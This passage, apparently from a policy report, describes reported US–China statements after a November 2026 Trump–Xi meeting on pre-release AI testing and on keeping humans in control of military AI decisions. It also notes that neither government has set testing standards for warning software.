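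Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful if it ever extended to military systems.

Afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent announced a broader agreement between the two countries that a person must take part before either begins a "major military operation". His reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would count as a major operation. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news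 agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. None of these published commitments sets a standard for warning software or requires a government to test what happens when a hurried crew uses that software with a sensor missing.
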